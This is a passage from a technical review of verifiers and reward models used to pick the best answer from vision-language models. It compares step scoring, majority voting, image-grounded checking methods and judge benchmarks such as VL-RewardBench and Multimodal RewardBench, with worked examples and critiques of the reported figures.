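The VisualPRM comparison also favours step scoring in some ways. The training solutions average 5.6 steps, so the step model was trained on more than five times as many labels as the outcome model, which may explain part of its lead. InternVL2.5 models generated those solutions, and at 128 samples the lead was about twice as large for InternVL2.5-8B as for MiniCPM-V2.6. The step model may depend more than the outcome model on solutions being divided into steps as they were in training, although two generators are too few to establish this.

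The one-shot result suggests that training on step labels and averaging step scores are separate choices. Ong, Pala and colleagues trained their verifiers on step labels but got better results from a single score for the whole solution. The verifiers were not trained on steps that follow an error, so their scores for those steps may have been unreliable, which would make an average worse. This cannot be the whole explanation, because VisualPRM lost only half a point when its team trained it in a similar way. Together, the experiments give good evidence for training on step labels, but weaker evidence that averaging the step scores is the best way to use the resulting verifier.

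### Selection compared with voting

Majority voting is a stricter baseline for a verifier than a single answer, because it uses the same samples and no second model. With eight samples, VisualPRM added 8.4 points to InternVL2.5-8B's score, but voting alone would have added 6.0. For MiniCPM-V2.6, voting would have added 3.7 of the 8.0 points. But VisualPRM with eight samples beat voting with 128 for both generators, so a good verifier can greatly reduce the number of samples needed.

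The advantage was smaller with newer generators. In their October 2026 paper on BayesianPRM, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues drew 16 answers per question from InternVL3-8B on four benchmarks. A single answer was right 51.8% of the time. Choosing by vote raised this to 54.3%, using a standard step scorer to 55.0%, and using BayesianPRM to 56.5%.

The standard scorer's small lead over voting came mainly from one benchmark, the version of MathVerse that puts the whole question in the image, where it scored 50.8% against 47.5%. Voting did better on MathVision and MMStar. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the generator, the standard scorer and voting tied at 52.2%, while BayesianPRM reached 53.1%. The standard scorer's results on single benchmarks typically varied by about a point between training runs, so its average lead over voting is not convincing. BayesianPRM's lead is clearer with InternVL3-8B, where it beat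 voting on all four benchmarks, than with Qwen3-VL-8B, where voting did better on MathVision.

All the scorers in that paper were trained on VisualPRM400K, whose labels came from the older InternVL2.5 models. This mismatch with the newer generators may be one reason the standard scorer did worse relative to voting than VisualPRM had. Another may be that the newer generators' most common answers are more often right. The papers use different benchmarks and numbers of samples, so their results can't show whether either explanation is right.

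Ong, Pala and colleagues also found that their verifiers did better than voting with smaller generators, but about the same with Gemma3-27B. On PuzzleVQA, which tests abstract patterns, choosing with the 7-billion-parameter verifier raised Gemma3-27B's accuracy from 50.8% to 67.6%. The team describes such gains as hidden reasoning ability that the verifier brings out. But if voting does about as well, most of the gain probably comes from repeated sampling.

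### Where test-time scaling helps

*Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (December 2025) compares voting with best-of-N on MathVista and MMMU. In the table, the single answer comes from a step-by-step reasoning prompt, and the best-of-N figures use an external verifier to choose the answer. The verifier on MMMU was Google's Gemini 2, while the MathVista runs with open generators used no closed models.

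| Benchmark and generator | Single answer | Majority voting | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.7% | 79.6% | 75.4% |
| MathVista, Mulberry-8B | 62.1% | 70.6% | 64.5% |
| MathVista, InternVL2.5-8B | 63.0% | 73.5% | 66.4% |
| MathVista, GPT-4o mini | 65.9% | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| MathVista, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.8% | 84.4% | 85.8% |
| MMMU, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.1% | 45.2% | 47.1% |
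| MMMU, Mulberry-8B | 39.0% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| MMMU, InternVL2.5-8B | 45.2% | 42.9% | 43.3% |
| MMMU, Claude 3 Haiku | 36.7% | 38.6% | 43.8% |
| MMMU, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 62.5% | 67.6% |

On MathVista, voting beat best-of-N by 4 to 7 points for all three open generators. On MMMU, where a much stronger model did the scoring, best-of-N won in four of five cases. But for two of the open generators, best-of-N did worse than a single answer. The test samples are also small. All the MathVista percentages are consistent with a test set of 211 questions, so a gap of 4.3 points would be only nine questions.

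A verifier that is much better at solving problems than the generator is worth using only if scoring an answer costs much less than writing one. With Gemini scoring its answers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 47.1% on MMMU, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 61.4% when it answered the questions itself.

The same study tested two of the generators on MMBench questions, which total 162 across 20 categories and mostly require recognising what is in a picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 132 right when it answered directly, 128 when it reasoned in steps, 129 with best-of-N and 140 with voting. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 128, 138, 137 and 139 in the same order, so nearly all of its improvement came from reasoning in steps rather than sampling. The team argues that if a model misperceives the image at the start, a vote among several lines of reasoning only repeats the mistake. Voting helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B a little, which suggests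 that some of its misperceptions varied from sample to sample.

### Reducing the cost

Most of the computation in best-of-N usually goes into generating answers, as Wang, Gao and colleagues point out. An obvious way to save is to draw fewer samples for easy questions. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues tested a rule called instance-adaptive scaling, which Park and colleagues had proposed earlier. It takes the verifier's estimate r of the chance that one sample will succeed, and calculates how many samples the system needs for a chance C of at least one correct answer:

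N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − r), rounded up and limited to a fixed maximum

This is the coverage formula solved for N. If C is 95%, a question with r = 0.5 gets 5 samples and one with r = 0.2 gets 14. If the verifier is overconfident, the rule draws too few samples. For example, if it estimates 0.5 when the true chance is 0.2, the system draws 5 samples, and the chance of at least one correct answer is 67% instead of 95%. Park and colleagues therefore used a deliberately low estimate of r.

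With a maximum of 16 samples, the adaptive rule gave BayesianPRM an average accuracy of 56.1% on InternVL3-8B's answers, compared with 56.5% when it always used 16. For the standard scorer, the averages were 54.9% and 55.0%. The rule did little harm to accuracy, but these figures don't measure how much computation it saved.

The compute used for verification matters more when the verifier writes a critique and the system averages several verdicts per answer. Bandit algorithms, which divide a limited number of trials among options of unknown quality, could reduce the number of verifier calls. One of them, successive halving, drops the weaker half of the options after each round. With 16 answers and eight verdicts each, a system makes 128 calls. If it instead uses successive halving and collects two verdicts per remaining answer in each round, it makes 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 = 60 calls, and the last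 two answers still get eight verdicts each. However, an unlucky verdict can eliminate a correct answer early, and the method cannot fix a mistake that the verifier makes every time.

Another approach is to make the verifier very small. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, trained one with about 2 million parameters. At the end of each reasoning step, it reads the generator's hidden states (the numbers the network computes internally as it writes) instead of the solution's text. The generator has already computed these states, so the verifier adds very little computation. It learns from the generator's own solutions and needs only labels for the final answers.

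On four text-only mathematics benchmarks, Li and Zhu's verifier, which reads the generator's hidden states, matched or beat a text-reading verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 combinations of generator and benchmark. Both are far smaller than VisualPRM, which has 8 billion parameters, so the result does not show that hidden states can replace a large verifier. The method also requires access to the generator's internals, which companies that sell closed models do not normally provide. On questions about images, if the generator misreads a bar in a chart without any internal sign of doubt, its hidden states may contain nothing that reveals the error.

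## Checking the answer against the image

When a verifier scores a step that describes a picture, the score depends on how both the generator and the verifier read the picture. A low score can mean that either model misread it. A high score can mean that both read it correctly, but it can also mean that both made the same mistake or that the verifier rewarded a fluent description without checking it against the picture.

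Suppose a diagram shows a triangle with angles of 50° at A and 60° at B, and the question asks for the angle at C, which is 70°. Solution 1 misreads the angle at A as 30° and calculates 180 − 30 − 60 = 90. Solution 2 reads both angles correctly and gets 70. The arithmetic in solution 1 is valid, so a verifier that checks only the text will miss the error. A verifier that checks the diagram but also misreads the angle at A as 30° will do worse, because it will reject the correct reading in solution 2.

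Both kinds of mistake occur in practice. *Grounding the Score* shows VisualPRM rewarding a step about a "cylindrical hole" that is not in the figure. *TIM-PRM* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classified 57 steps that VisualPRM had misjudged. In 20 of them, the largest group but only about a third of the total, VisualPRM had missed a misreading of the image. In another 19, it had given a low score to an opening step that only restated the question, probably because its training labels reflected the difficulty of the question. *VL-RewardBench* likewise found that judges fail mainly at basic perception.

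An answer key makes it easier to tell errors in seeing the image from errors in reasoning about it. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) uses a text-only model to check whether the generator's written description of the image is enough to reach the known answer. If it is not, the error was in seeing. Because the method needs the known answer, it suits training but not choosing among answers at test time.

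### The effect of a plausible explanation

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much supporting text affects a judge's verdicts. They gave 14 vision-language models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They then repeated the test with explanations added to the same answers.

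| What accompanied the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A short justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| A chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

An ordinary justification misled the judges as much as a persuasive argument. Text with no details about the question did not mislead them, so the judges were responding to the content of the explanations. Knowing the answer protected them only partly. On easy questions that the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive arguments still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

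The harm depends on how a system uses the verdicts. The explanations made judges more likely to accept any answer, but on average no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In best-of-N, every candidate usually comes with its reasoning, so a general rise in scores doesn't necessarily change which one is chosen. A system that returns the first accepted answer is more likely to be harmed. If 40% of sampled answers are correct, the average rates in the table imply that 47% of accepted answers are correct without explanations and 45% with a chain of thought. The drop is small mostly because the judges improved so little on the original 40% even without explanations.

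Cai and colleagues also tried changing the prompt. Telling judges to be conservative increased their rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and having them answer the question first increased it by 13%, but the effects varied between models. In a test with 12 judges, drawing a red box around the object named in the answer reduced rejection of wrong answers from 57.5% to 50.3%. Directing a judge to the right part of an image therefore does not ensure that it checks the claim.

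### Questions that depend on the text or the image

Tu, Feng and colleagues found that choosing among GPT-4o's samples raised accuracy on problems in the MathVerse benchmark that are presented mostly in words, but lowered it on those presented mostly in a diagram. On the text-dominant problems, accuracy rose from 58.9% with a single answer to 62.2% when selecting with outcome scores and 62.0% with process scores. On the visual-dominant problems, it fell from 51.0% to 49.0% and 48.9%, respectively. The selection figures are averages over the seven prompted models described earlier.

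The team concludes that such models are better at criticising text than at checking images. That is plausible, but the judges may not be responsible for the whole loss. GPT-4o produced the single answer without random sampling, while the candidates were random samples. If random sampling makes GPT-4o worse at reading diagrams, a random pick from the candidates would also score below the single answer. Comparing the judges' picks with random picks would separate the two effects.

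Training can also change the result. On the version of MathVerse that puts the whole question in the image, selecting answers with VisualPRM raised InternVL2.5-8B's accuracy from 22.8% to 35.8%. InternVL2.5-8B is much weaker than GPT-4o, so it has more room to improve, but the result shows that selection can help on questions that depend heavily on the image.

### Extracting the facts once

*Grounding the Score* (March 2026), mentioned earlier, calls its method explicit visual premise verification, or EVPV. It works as follows:

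1. The generator writes down what each step assumes about the image, such as "the angle at A is 30°", or marks the step as not depending on the image.
2. A 7-billion-parameter extractor reads the image and the question once. It lists numbers, relations such as parallel lines, and the way the parts of the figure fit together, with a confidence for each fact.
3. A program gives each assumption a support score p between 0 and 1. For a number, p is the extractor's confidence if the two values differ by less than 15%, and zero otherwise.
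4. The geometric mean of these support scores is the solution's visual reliability, r.
5. The program multiplies the verifier's score for each image-dependent step by a discount α, and leaves the other steps unchanged.

The discount is

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(r − 0.5)))

The verifier's step scores run from −1 to 1, with zero as neutral. Suppose it gives 0.9 to all three steps of both triangle solutions, and the extractor lists 50° and 60° with a confidence of 0.95. Solution 1 has an unsupported assumption, so r is close to zero and α is 0.007. The scores for its two reading steps fall to almost zero, while the subtraction step stays at 0.9. For solution 2, r is 0.95 and α is 0.99, so its scores barely change. EVPV then converts the scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and takes their geometric mean, which is 0.62 for solution 1 and 0.95 for solution 2, whereas the two would have tied without the discount.

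With a 15% tolerance, the program accepts small misreadings. If a solution reads a bar of 45 as 40, the error is 12.5% of the stated value, so the program counts the reading as supported.

The discount also moves negative scores toward zero. If the verifier had correctly given the step with the misread angle −0.8, the discount would have raised that score almost to zero and the solution's total from 0.45 to 0.62. When a step rests on an unsupported assumption, EVPV therefore nearly cancels the verifier's score, even if the low score was correct.

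The table compares EVPV's own trained verifier with VisualPRM at choosing among eight answers. The first three columns of results are plain averages over six benchmarks, and the last two are for the version of MathVerse that puts the whole question in the image.

| Generator | Single answer | VisualPRM | EVPV | VisualPRM, MathVerse | EVPV, MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 36.7% | 45.1% | 46.4% | 35.8% | 29.5% |
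| InternVL2.5-26B | 41.1% | 49.6% | 50.5% | 39.1% | 32.5% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 48.5% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 46.7% | 47.7% |

EVPV has a higher average than VisualPRM with all three generators, but with the two smaller ones it is more than six points behind on MathVerse, where checking the image should matter most. VisualPRM's overall scores for the two larger generators are identical to those its own team published, so the two methods probably chose from different sets of answers, written in response to different prompts, which makes their scores harder to compare.

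The discount itself seems to contribute little. The team also ranked solutions by the share of steps with a positive score. The discount cannot affect this ranking, because multiplying a score by a positive number does not change its sign, yet average accuracy was only 0.7 to 1.0 points lower. Most of the gain must therefore come from something else, probably the trained verifier, which evidently receives the list of facts as part of its input.

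On human-labelled steps, the verifier's F1 score was 67.5 with both the image and the list of facts, 62.1 with only the image, 54.9 with only the facts and 48.2 with neither. The facts help, but they cannot replace the image. When the team shuffled the facts so that they no longer described the figure correctly, the score fell to 59.8, which is lower than with the image alone.

The extractor makes a fair number of mistakes. When people checked its output for 534 questions, the image supported 82% of the extracted facts, and only 74% of those about relations. The lists included 92% of the facts needed. EVPV uses the same list for every candidate, so a single error affects all of them. If the extractor reads the angle at A as 30°, the scores in the example reverse and solution 1 wins. If it leaves the angle out, EVPV discounts both solutions and they tie again.

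Sharing one list does limit the extra computation to a single extraction per question, on top of the usual scoring. The method also relies on the generator to identify in its output what it took from the image. In an audit of 1,780 steps, InternVL2.5-8B failed to do so for 10.6% of the steps that needed the image, and the 38-billion-parameter version for 1.2%.

### Looking again before judging

Kuang and colleagues' verifier determines at each step of a solution whether it needs more evidence from the image. If it does, it sends an open question, such as "What is the shape of the graph?", to a separate tool and compares the reply with the step. Asking "Is the graph a parabola?" would reveal the solution's claim and might make the tool more likely to answer yes.

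A wrong reply from the tool affects only the step being checked, unless the tool repeats its mistake. But *Grounding the Score* reports about one call for every five steps, so eight solutions of six steps each would need about ten calls, compared with one extraction for EVPV. The benefit is also uncertain. The 8-billion-parameter verifier had an F1 score of 61.7 on human-labelled steps, while Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model of the same size, scored 61.1 with prompting alone. Kuang and colleagues report a large lead over VisualPRM, but they measured VisualPRM at 55.9, well below the 62.0 its own team reported.

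*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) instead has the judge do all the checking in one written analysis. To compare two responses, the judge first describes the images, then lists the claims in each response, checks each claim against the description, and evaluates both responses before scoring them from 1 to 10. Describing the images first matters because vision-language models tend to attend less to the image as they write more text.

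Kumar and colleagues tested the prompt alone on an untrained model, with 500 examples of each task. Accuracy rose from 62.4% with open-ended reasoning to 66.2% with the prompt for judging image edits, and from 53.4% to 55.1% for judging visual reasoning. The second gain is only eight or nine examples, so it could easily be due to chance.

They then trained the judge with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts and consistency. To test consistency, they swapped the order of the two responses, along with the descriptions and claims already written about them, and rewarded the judge if it still preferred the same response. The trained judge averaged 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 76.3% for Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro. But three of the benchmark's four parts concern generated or edited images. On the visual reasoning part, which is closest to choosing among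 answers, Gemini led by 79.5% to 76.4%. The paper does not compare the trained judge with one trained on the same data without the checking steps, so it is unclear how much those steps contributed.

In another experiment, the untrained model judged examples with the right image, a blank image or an image from another example. Its accuracy was close to chance with the blank and wrong images, and its consistency was lowest with the wrong image. An accurate description of the wrong image conflicts with the claims in both responses, so it misleads the model much as the shuffled facts misled EVPV's verifier.

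MJ1 uses the same model to describe the image and to judge the claims, so a misread angle in the description will carry through every later check. The judge also sees both responses before it describes the image, so their claims could influence its description. Like R1-Reward, MJ1 compares answers in pairs, which takes a lot of compute when choosing the best of N answers. Kumar and colleagues did not test it for best-of-N.

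### Spending a budget on local checks

*Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) checks only claims that could change which answer wins. Suppose five of eight solutions to a triangle problem read the angle at A as 30° and three read it as 50°. If a check against the image confirms 50°, that counts for three solutions and against five. If all eight agree on the angle at B, checking it wouldn't help choose between them, because their scores would rise or fall together.

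The system starts from the majority vote and has a fixed budget. At each point, it estimates how much every available check would be expected to raise the top score, divides by the check's cost, and runs the one with the best ratio. It then updates the scores of all the answers that the claim affects:

new log-odds = old log-odds ± ln(κ / (1 − κ))

The sign depends on whether the result supports or contradicts the answer. The weight κ measures how well this type of check has distinguished right answers from wrong ones. With κ = 0.62, a score of 0.5 rises to 0.62 or falls to 0.38. With κ = 0.5, the score stays the same, and with κ below 0.5, a supporting result lowers it.

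In theory, sharing checks across candidates can greatly reduce the number of checks needed. If 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims, six perfect checks are enough to identify the right one, while checking whole answers one at a time takes 60 checks to exceed a 95% chance of success. In practice, candidates are much less varied and checks are sometimes wrong.

The researchers tested the method on four sets of medical image questions, with 16 answers per question. A 30-billion-parameter model generated the answers and a 235-billion-parameter model checked them.

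| Dataset | Majority vote | Answers corrected | Answers made wrong | Net change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Med | 63.3% | 38 | 32 | +0.26 |
| PathVQA | 29.3% | 208 | 165 | +0.43 |
| PMC-VQA | 36.4% | 240 | 182 | +0.58 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 33.4% | 20 | 12 | +0.40 |

The gains are tiny, and only those on PathVQA and PMC-VQA are statistically distinguishable from zero. The main reason for the small gains seems to be that the local checks were poor. When the larger model checked a claim against the whole image, κ was between 0.50 and 0.54, so the check was almost uninformative. Some checks designed for radiology were misleading on pathology images, with κ as low as 0.28. Judging a whole answer had a higher κ than any local check in all four datasets, which weakens the case for splitting answers into claims, at least with this model and these questions.

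A low κ limits the damage from unreliable checks, but estimating κ requires questions with known answers. Zhang, Fang and colleagues estimated it on the same questions they used for the test, so the method might do worse on new ones. They also didn't measure computing time. Instead, they assigned 1 unit of computation to a structured check, 4 to a model's check of one claim and 8 to judging a whole answer. The method also can't choose a correct answer if none was sampled. On MedXpertQA-MM, 706 of the 1,333 questions that the vote got wrong had no correct answer among the 16 candidates.

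An alternative that takes much less compute is *LookBack* (2026), which scores answers using the generator's internal signals of confidence and image use, with no further model calls. But a generator can rely heavily on an image and still misread it.

### Checks that every answer must pass

Failing certain requirements is enough to rule an answer out. *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* describes a system that uses software tools to remove every candidate that fails a basic check, then ranks the rest by softer criteria. If no candidate passes, it selects none. In tests on programming, document questions and robot planning, the largest gains came from combining the strict checks with a comparison of the remaining candidates. Letting a model adjust the weights of the softer criteria for each task added no measurable improvement.

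Only the robot planning involved images. Four vision-language models wrote plans for 15 scenes, and software checked that each plan used valid commands, referred to objects in the scene and required only movements the arm could make. The number of scenes with a successful and safe plan rose by one for one model (from 80% to 87%), stayed the same for two, and fell by one for the fourth (from 80% to 73%).

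Such checks take little computation, but someone has to design them for each type of task, and the tools have to be accurate. For most charts and diagrams, the nearest equivalent is a fact extractor like EVPV's, which is too unreliable to reject answers on its own. If it misread the angle at A, it would reject every correct solution, no matter how many the generator writes.

Strict checks are safer for requirements that don't depend on reading the image, such as that the final answer is one of the options or that a triangle's angles add up to 180°. But these checks catch fewer errors. Solution 1 would pass the angle check, because 30, 60 and 90 add up to 180.

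## Benchmarks for vision-language verifiers

Developers test verifiers in three main ways. A pairwise test gives the verifier two answers to the same question and measures how often it picks the better one. A step-level test measures how well it finds the wrong steps in a solution. The most direct test uses the verifier for best-of-N selection and measures the accuracy of the selected answers.

Measuring best-of-N accuracy directly takes the most computation. With 1,000 questions and N = 8, a generator must write 8,000 full solutions for the verifier to score. A team can save these solutions and reuse them to test other verifiers, but the results then apply to only one generator, and VisualPRM's results showed that the same verifier can help one generator much more than another. Wang, Gao and colleagues cite both the computation and the dependence on the generator as reasons for building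 a benchmark with fixed solutions. However, scores on fixed solutions are useful for choosing among answers only if they predict best-of-N results.

### VL-RewardBench

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,250 pairs of answers: 749 that test for invented image content, 318 to reasoning problems and 183 to general requests. The invented-content and general pairs came from public datasets with the better answer already marked. Four small vision-language models judged each of these pairs three times, and the team kept only the pairs that all four got wrong. People then removed pairs with wrong or ambiguous labels, which reduced 3,785 pairs to 932. For the reasoning pairs, which did not go through this filter, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers, GPT-4o drafted the labels, and people checked them.

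The filter helps explain why so many models scored below 50%. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four filtering models, got 19.1% of the invented-content pairs right, but 51.1% of the unfiltered reasoning pairs. When Li and colleagues drew pairs at random instead, Gemini models scored above 95%. The pairs in VL-RewardBench are unusually hard, so a judge that scores low on it may be much more accurate on ordinary pairs.

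Li and colleagues conclude that judges fail mainly at perception. GPT-4o mini misjudged 67.9% of the pairs that depended on whether an object was in the picture, while the average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8%. The filter probably accounts for much of this gap, because it removed the easy perception pairs but kept the easy reasoning pairs. The strongest judges showed no consistent gap. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 72.5% of the invented-content pairs and 64.2% of the reasoning pairs, while GPT-4o was right on 67.6% and 70.5%.

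The filter also affects the finding that training LLaVA-OneVision-7B to judge answers by scoring them one at a time raised its accuracy by 14.7 points, from 38.2% to 52.9%. Chance is 50%. A model from the same family was among the four filters, so almost any change to its judgements would have helped. A version trained to compare two answers gained 9.2 points but was still below 50%.

Later verifiers are clearly better than chance, but their ranking depends on how one averages the categories. *Learning What Matters* reports that Skywork-VL Reward scores 73.0% over all pairs and IXC-2.5-Reward scores 66.2%. When the three categories count equally, as Li and colleagues recommend, the scores are 68.8% and 68.6%. Skywork's larger lead over all pairs comes from the invented-content pairs, which make up 60% of the benchmark.

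### Multimodal RewardBench

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a broader set of 5,211 answer pairs covering general correctness, general preference, specialist knowledge, reasoning, safety and short visual questions. Experts labelled slightly less than half of the pairs, those with long answers on general topics, specialist subjects and mathematics. The other labels come from existing datasets. In early 2025, the best judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 72%.

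For the knowledge and mathematics pairs, one model answered each question ten times, and the team paired a right answer with a wrong one. These pairs resemble the choices a verifier faces in best-of-N, except that experts discarded about 40% of the candidate pairs because the right answer rested on faulty reasoning. Best-of-N accuracy counts such answers as correct.

The 1,200 short visual questions test judging less well because the verifier sees only a correct and an incorrect option, with no reasoning to evaluate. Choosing between them is much the same as answering a two-option question.

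Half of the safety pairs ask about a person in a photograph, for instance whether the person is rich or poor, and the right answer is always "unclear". The team could not release the other half because of the source dataset's licence. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) left out the safety pairs in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* because a judge that always picks "unclear" would get a perfect score on the released half. R1-Reward's large lead over a scalar model on safety, described earlier, may therefore reflect only a habit of choosing "unclear".

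### VisualProcessBench and macro F1

Wang, Gao and colleagues built VisualProcessBench from 2,866 solutions, most of them written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QvQ-72B-Preview. People labelled 26,950 steps: 16,585 as correct, 7,691 as wrong and 2,674 as neutral. Neutral steps, which add no reasoning or information, don't count towards the score. The verifier has to judge every step, whereas in earlier text benchmarks it only had to find the first error.

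Because most of the scored steps are correct, the benchmark uses macro F1 instead of plain accuracy. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct steps and one for wrong steps. Each is calculated as

F1 = 2 × hits / (steps the judge assigns to the class + steps that belong to it)

Suppose 68 of 100 steps are correct and 32 are wrong. A lenient judge calls 90 of them correct and 10 wrong, but only 4 of those 10 are wrong. It has labelled 62 correct steps and 4 wrong ones properly, so its accuracy is 66%. Its F1 is 2 × 62 / (90 + 68) = 78.5% for correct steps and 2 × 4 / (10 + 32) = 19.0% for wrong steps. The average is 48.8%, about the same as for a coin toss.

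| Judge | Accuracy | F1, correct steps | F1, wrong steps | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every step | 68% | 81.0 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 57.6 | 39.0 | 48.3 |
| Rejects 10 steps, 4 of them wrong | 66% | 78.5 | 19.0 | 48.8 |
| Rejects 32 steps, 24 of them wrong | 84% | 88.2 | 75.0 | 81.6 |

InternVL2.5-8B closely resembles the lenient judge, with an F1 of 76.8 on correct steps and 19.2 on wrong ones, for a macro F1 of 48.0. The best macro F1 in early 2025 was 62.3, from Gemini 2.0 Flash, just ahead of VisualPRM. VRPRM has since reached 69.2.

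Macro F1 depends on the verifier's cutoff between correct and wrong steps, while best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers. A lenient verifier could still choose well if it gave wrong steps slightly lower scores than correct ones. The benchmark also pools steps from different questions, so a verifier can raise its score just by recognising hard questions, where more steps are wrong.

*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes two other benchmarks that cover reasoning steps. VLRMBench tests judgements of steps and of whole answers, and written critiques of errors. AI models annotated its data and people verified the results. SVIP turns each line of reasoning into a program, then uses the program to label the steps automatically for relevance, logic and the attributes of objects.

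### ViLBench's 600 questions

ViLBench measures best-of-N performance directly. Tu, Feng and colleagues favoured questions on which step scoring had beaten outcome scoring, so the benchmark's finding that step scoring is better partly reflects how they selected the questions.

This effect can be large. The team kept 600 of 5,848 questions, or about a tenth. Suppose the two methods were equally good and their differences on each question were random and normally distributed. The tenth of the questions most favourable to step scoring would still show an average advantage of about 1.75 standard deviations. That advantage would disappear with new answers, much as the actual advantage nearly did with the other three generators.

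The questions are still useful for comparing step verifiers with one another, particularly as the number of samples grows. Three general models prompted to score steps did worse with 16 samples than with eight, on average across generators. Qwen2.5-VL-7B dropped the most, from 29.0% to 26.7%. The two trained verifiers, URSA and ViLPRM, each improved by 0.3 points. These differences are small, but a pairwise benchmark could not have shown them.

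### Newer benchmarks and current scores

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of responses for each of four tasks. Three tasks involve generated or edited images, and the fourth, multimodal reasoning, is the closest to choosing among answers. In each reasoning pair, the better response has the right answer and reasoning that all three annotators accepted. The worse one has either a wrong answer or a right answer with seriously flawed reasoning. Hu and colleagues report human accuracy above 90%, though they had already removed pairs on which people disagreed.

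M-JudgeBench, by Chen, Yao and colleagues, has 3,712 pairs. Some compare two chains of thought, and others test for bias towards long or short answers. In another group, both solutions reach the right answer, but one contains an error that a model inserted.

The table shows overall scores on both benchmarks and scores on the parts that most resemble best-of-N. For Multimodal RewardBench 2, these parts are pairs of text responses. For M-JudgeBench, they are pairs of short solutions by the same model. In both cases, each pair has one right and one wrong answer.

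| Judge | Multimodal RewardBench 2, overall | Multimodal RewardBench 2, right or wrong answer | M-JudgeBench, overall | M-JudgeBench, same-model pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.3% | 82.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 72.2% | 80.3% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.9% | 65.6% | 64.8% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 56.5% | 49.6% | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.3% | 54.2% | 50.8% | 57.7% |
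| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.9% | 50.0% | 39.6% | 46.0% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. Many earlier studies used GPT-4o as a judge or a source of labels, but it is close to chance at telling right answers from wrong ones on these harder pairs.

On pairs with one right and one wrong answer, GPT-5 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by almost 15 points on Multimodal RewardBench 2 but trails it by 17 on M-JudgeBench. The gaps are too large to be due to chance, but the benchmarks differ in their questions, their prompts and the models that wrote the answers. For example, M-JudgeBench includes answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro itself and prompts general models to give a verdict without written reasoning.

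Overall scores on M-JudgeBench are low largely because of one subtask, which makes up about a quarter of the pairs. In each of these pairs, the better response is a bare correct answer, and the worse one is long reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 23.3% of the time, GPT-5 20.6% and GPT-4o 4.4%. Without this subtask, their overall scores would be about 79%, 69% and 65%. Chen, Yao and colleagues attribute the failures to length bias. But they used questions that all of the models that wrote the answers had got wrong, so the judges may have mistaken the wrong answer for the correct one. Best-of-N also rarely involves a choice between a bare answer and a full line of reasoning.

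On the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed a different bias, favouring responses that included images. When only one of the two responses had images, GPT-5 picked the better response 88.2% of the time if it was the one with images and 38.9% if it was the text-only one. The gap for Gemini 3 Pro was 17.9 percentage points. Anyone building a system whose generator sometimes marks up the image as it reasons would therefore need to check whether the verifier favours those answers.

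Scores on VL-RewardBench have risen faster than scores on the newer tests. When Chen, Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 142,000 public preference pairs, it improved from 63.9% to 77.2% on VL-RewardBench, but only from 50.8% to 53.5% on M-JudgeBench. One possible reason is that VL-RewardBench draws on public datasets that developers also use for training. The team removed overlapping questions, but a judge can still learn how the wrong answers in a dataset were made. In POVID, one of these datasets, the wrong answers are accurate image descriptions with errors inserted.

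Repeated judging has brought little improvement on these benchmarks. Taking a majority vote among nine verdicts raised the accuracy of the GPT and Gemini models on Multimodal RewardBench 2 by about one point, and did not improve Qwen3-VL's. On VL-RewardBench, taking five verdicts instead of one lowered Molmo-72B's accuracy by 2.6 points. A vote makes a judge's usual verdict more likely to win, even when that verdict is wrong. If a judge is right about a pair 40% of the time, a vote among five independent verdicts is right only 32% of the time.

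Omni-RewardBench, introduced in *Omni-Reward* (2025), tests whether a verifier can apply a criterion stated in words, across several kinds of media. The benchmark is more relevant to captions and other open-ended outputs than to questions with one right answer. *Lost in Translation* (2026) extends VL-RewardBench to 25 languages. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks do not examine judges' reliability closely enough.

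### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

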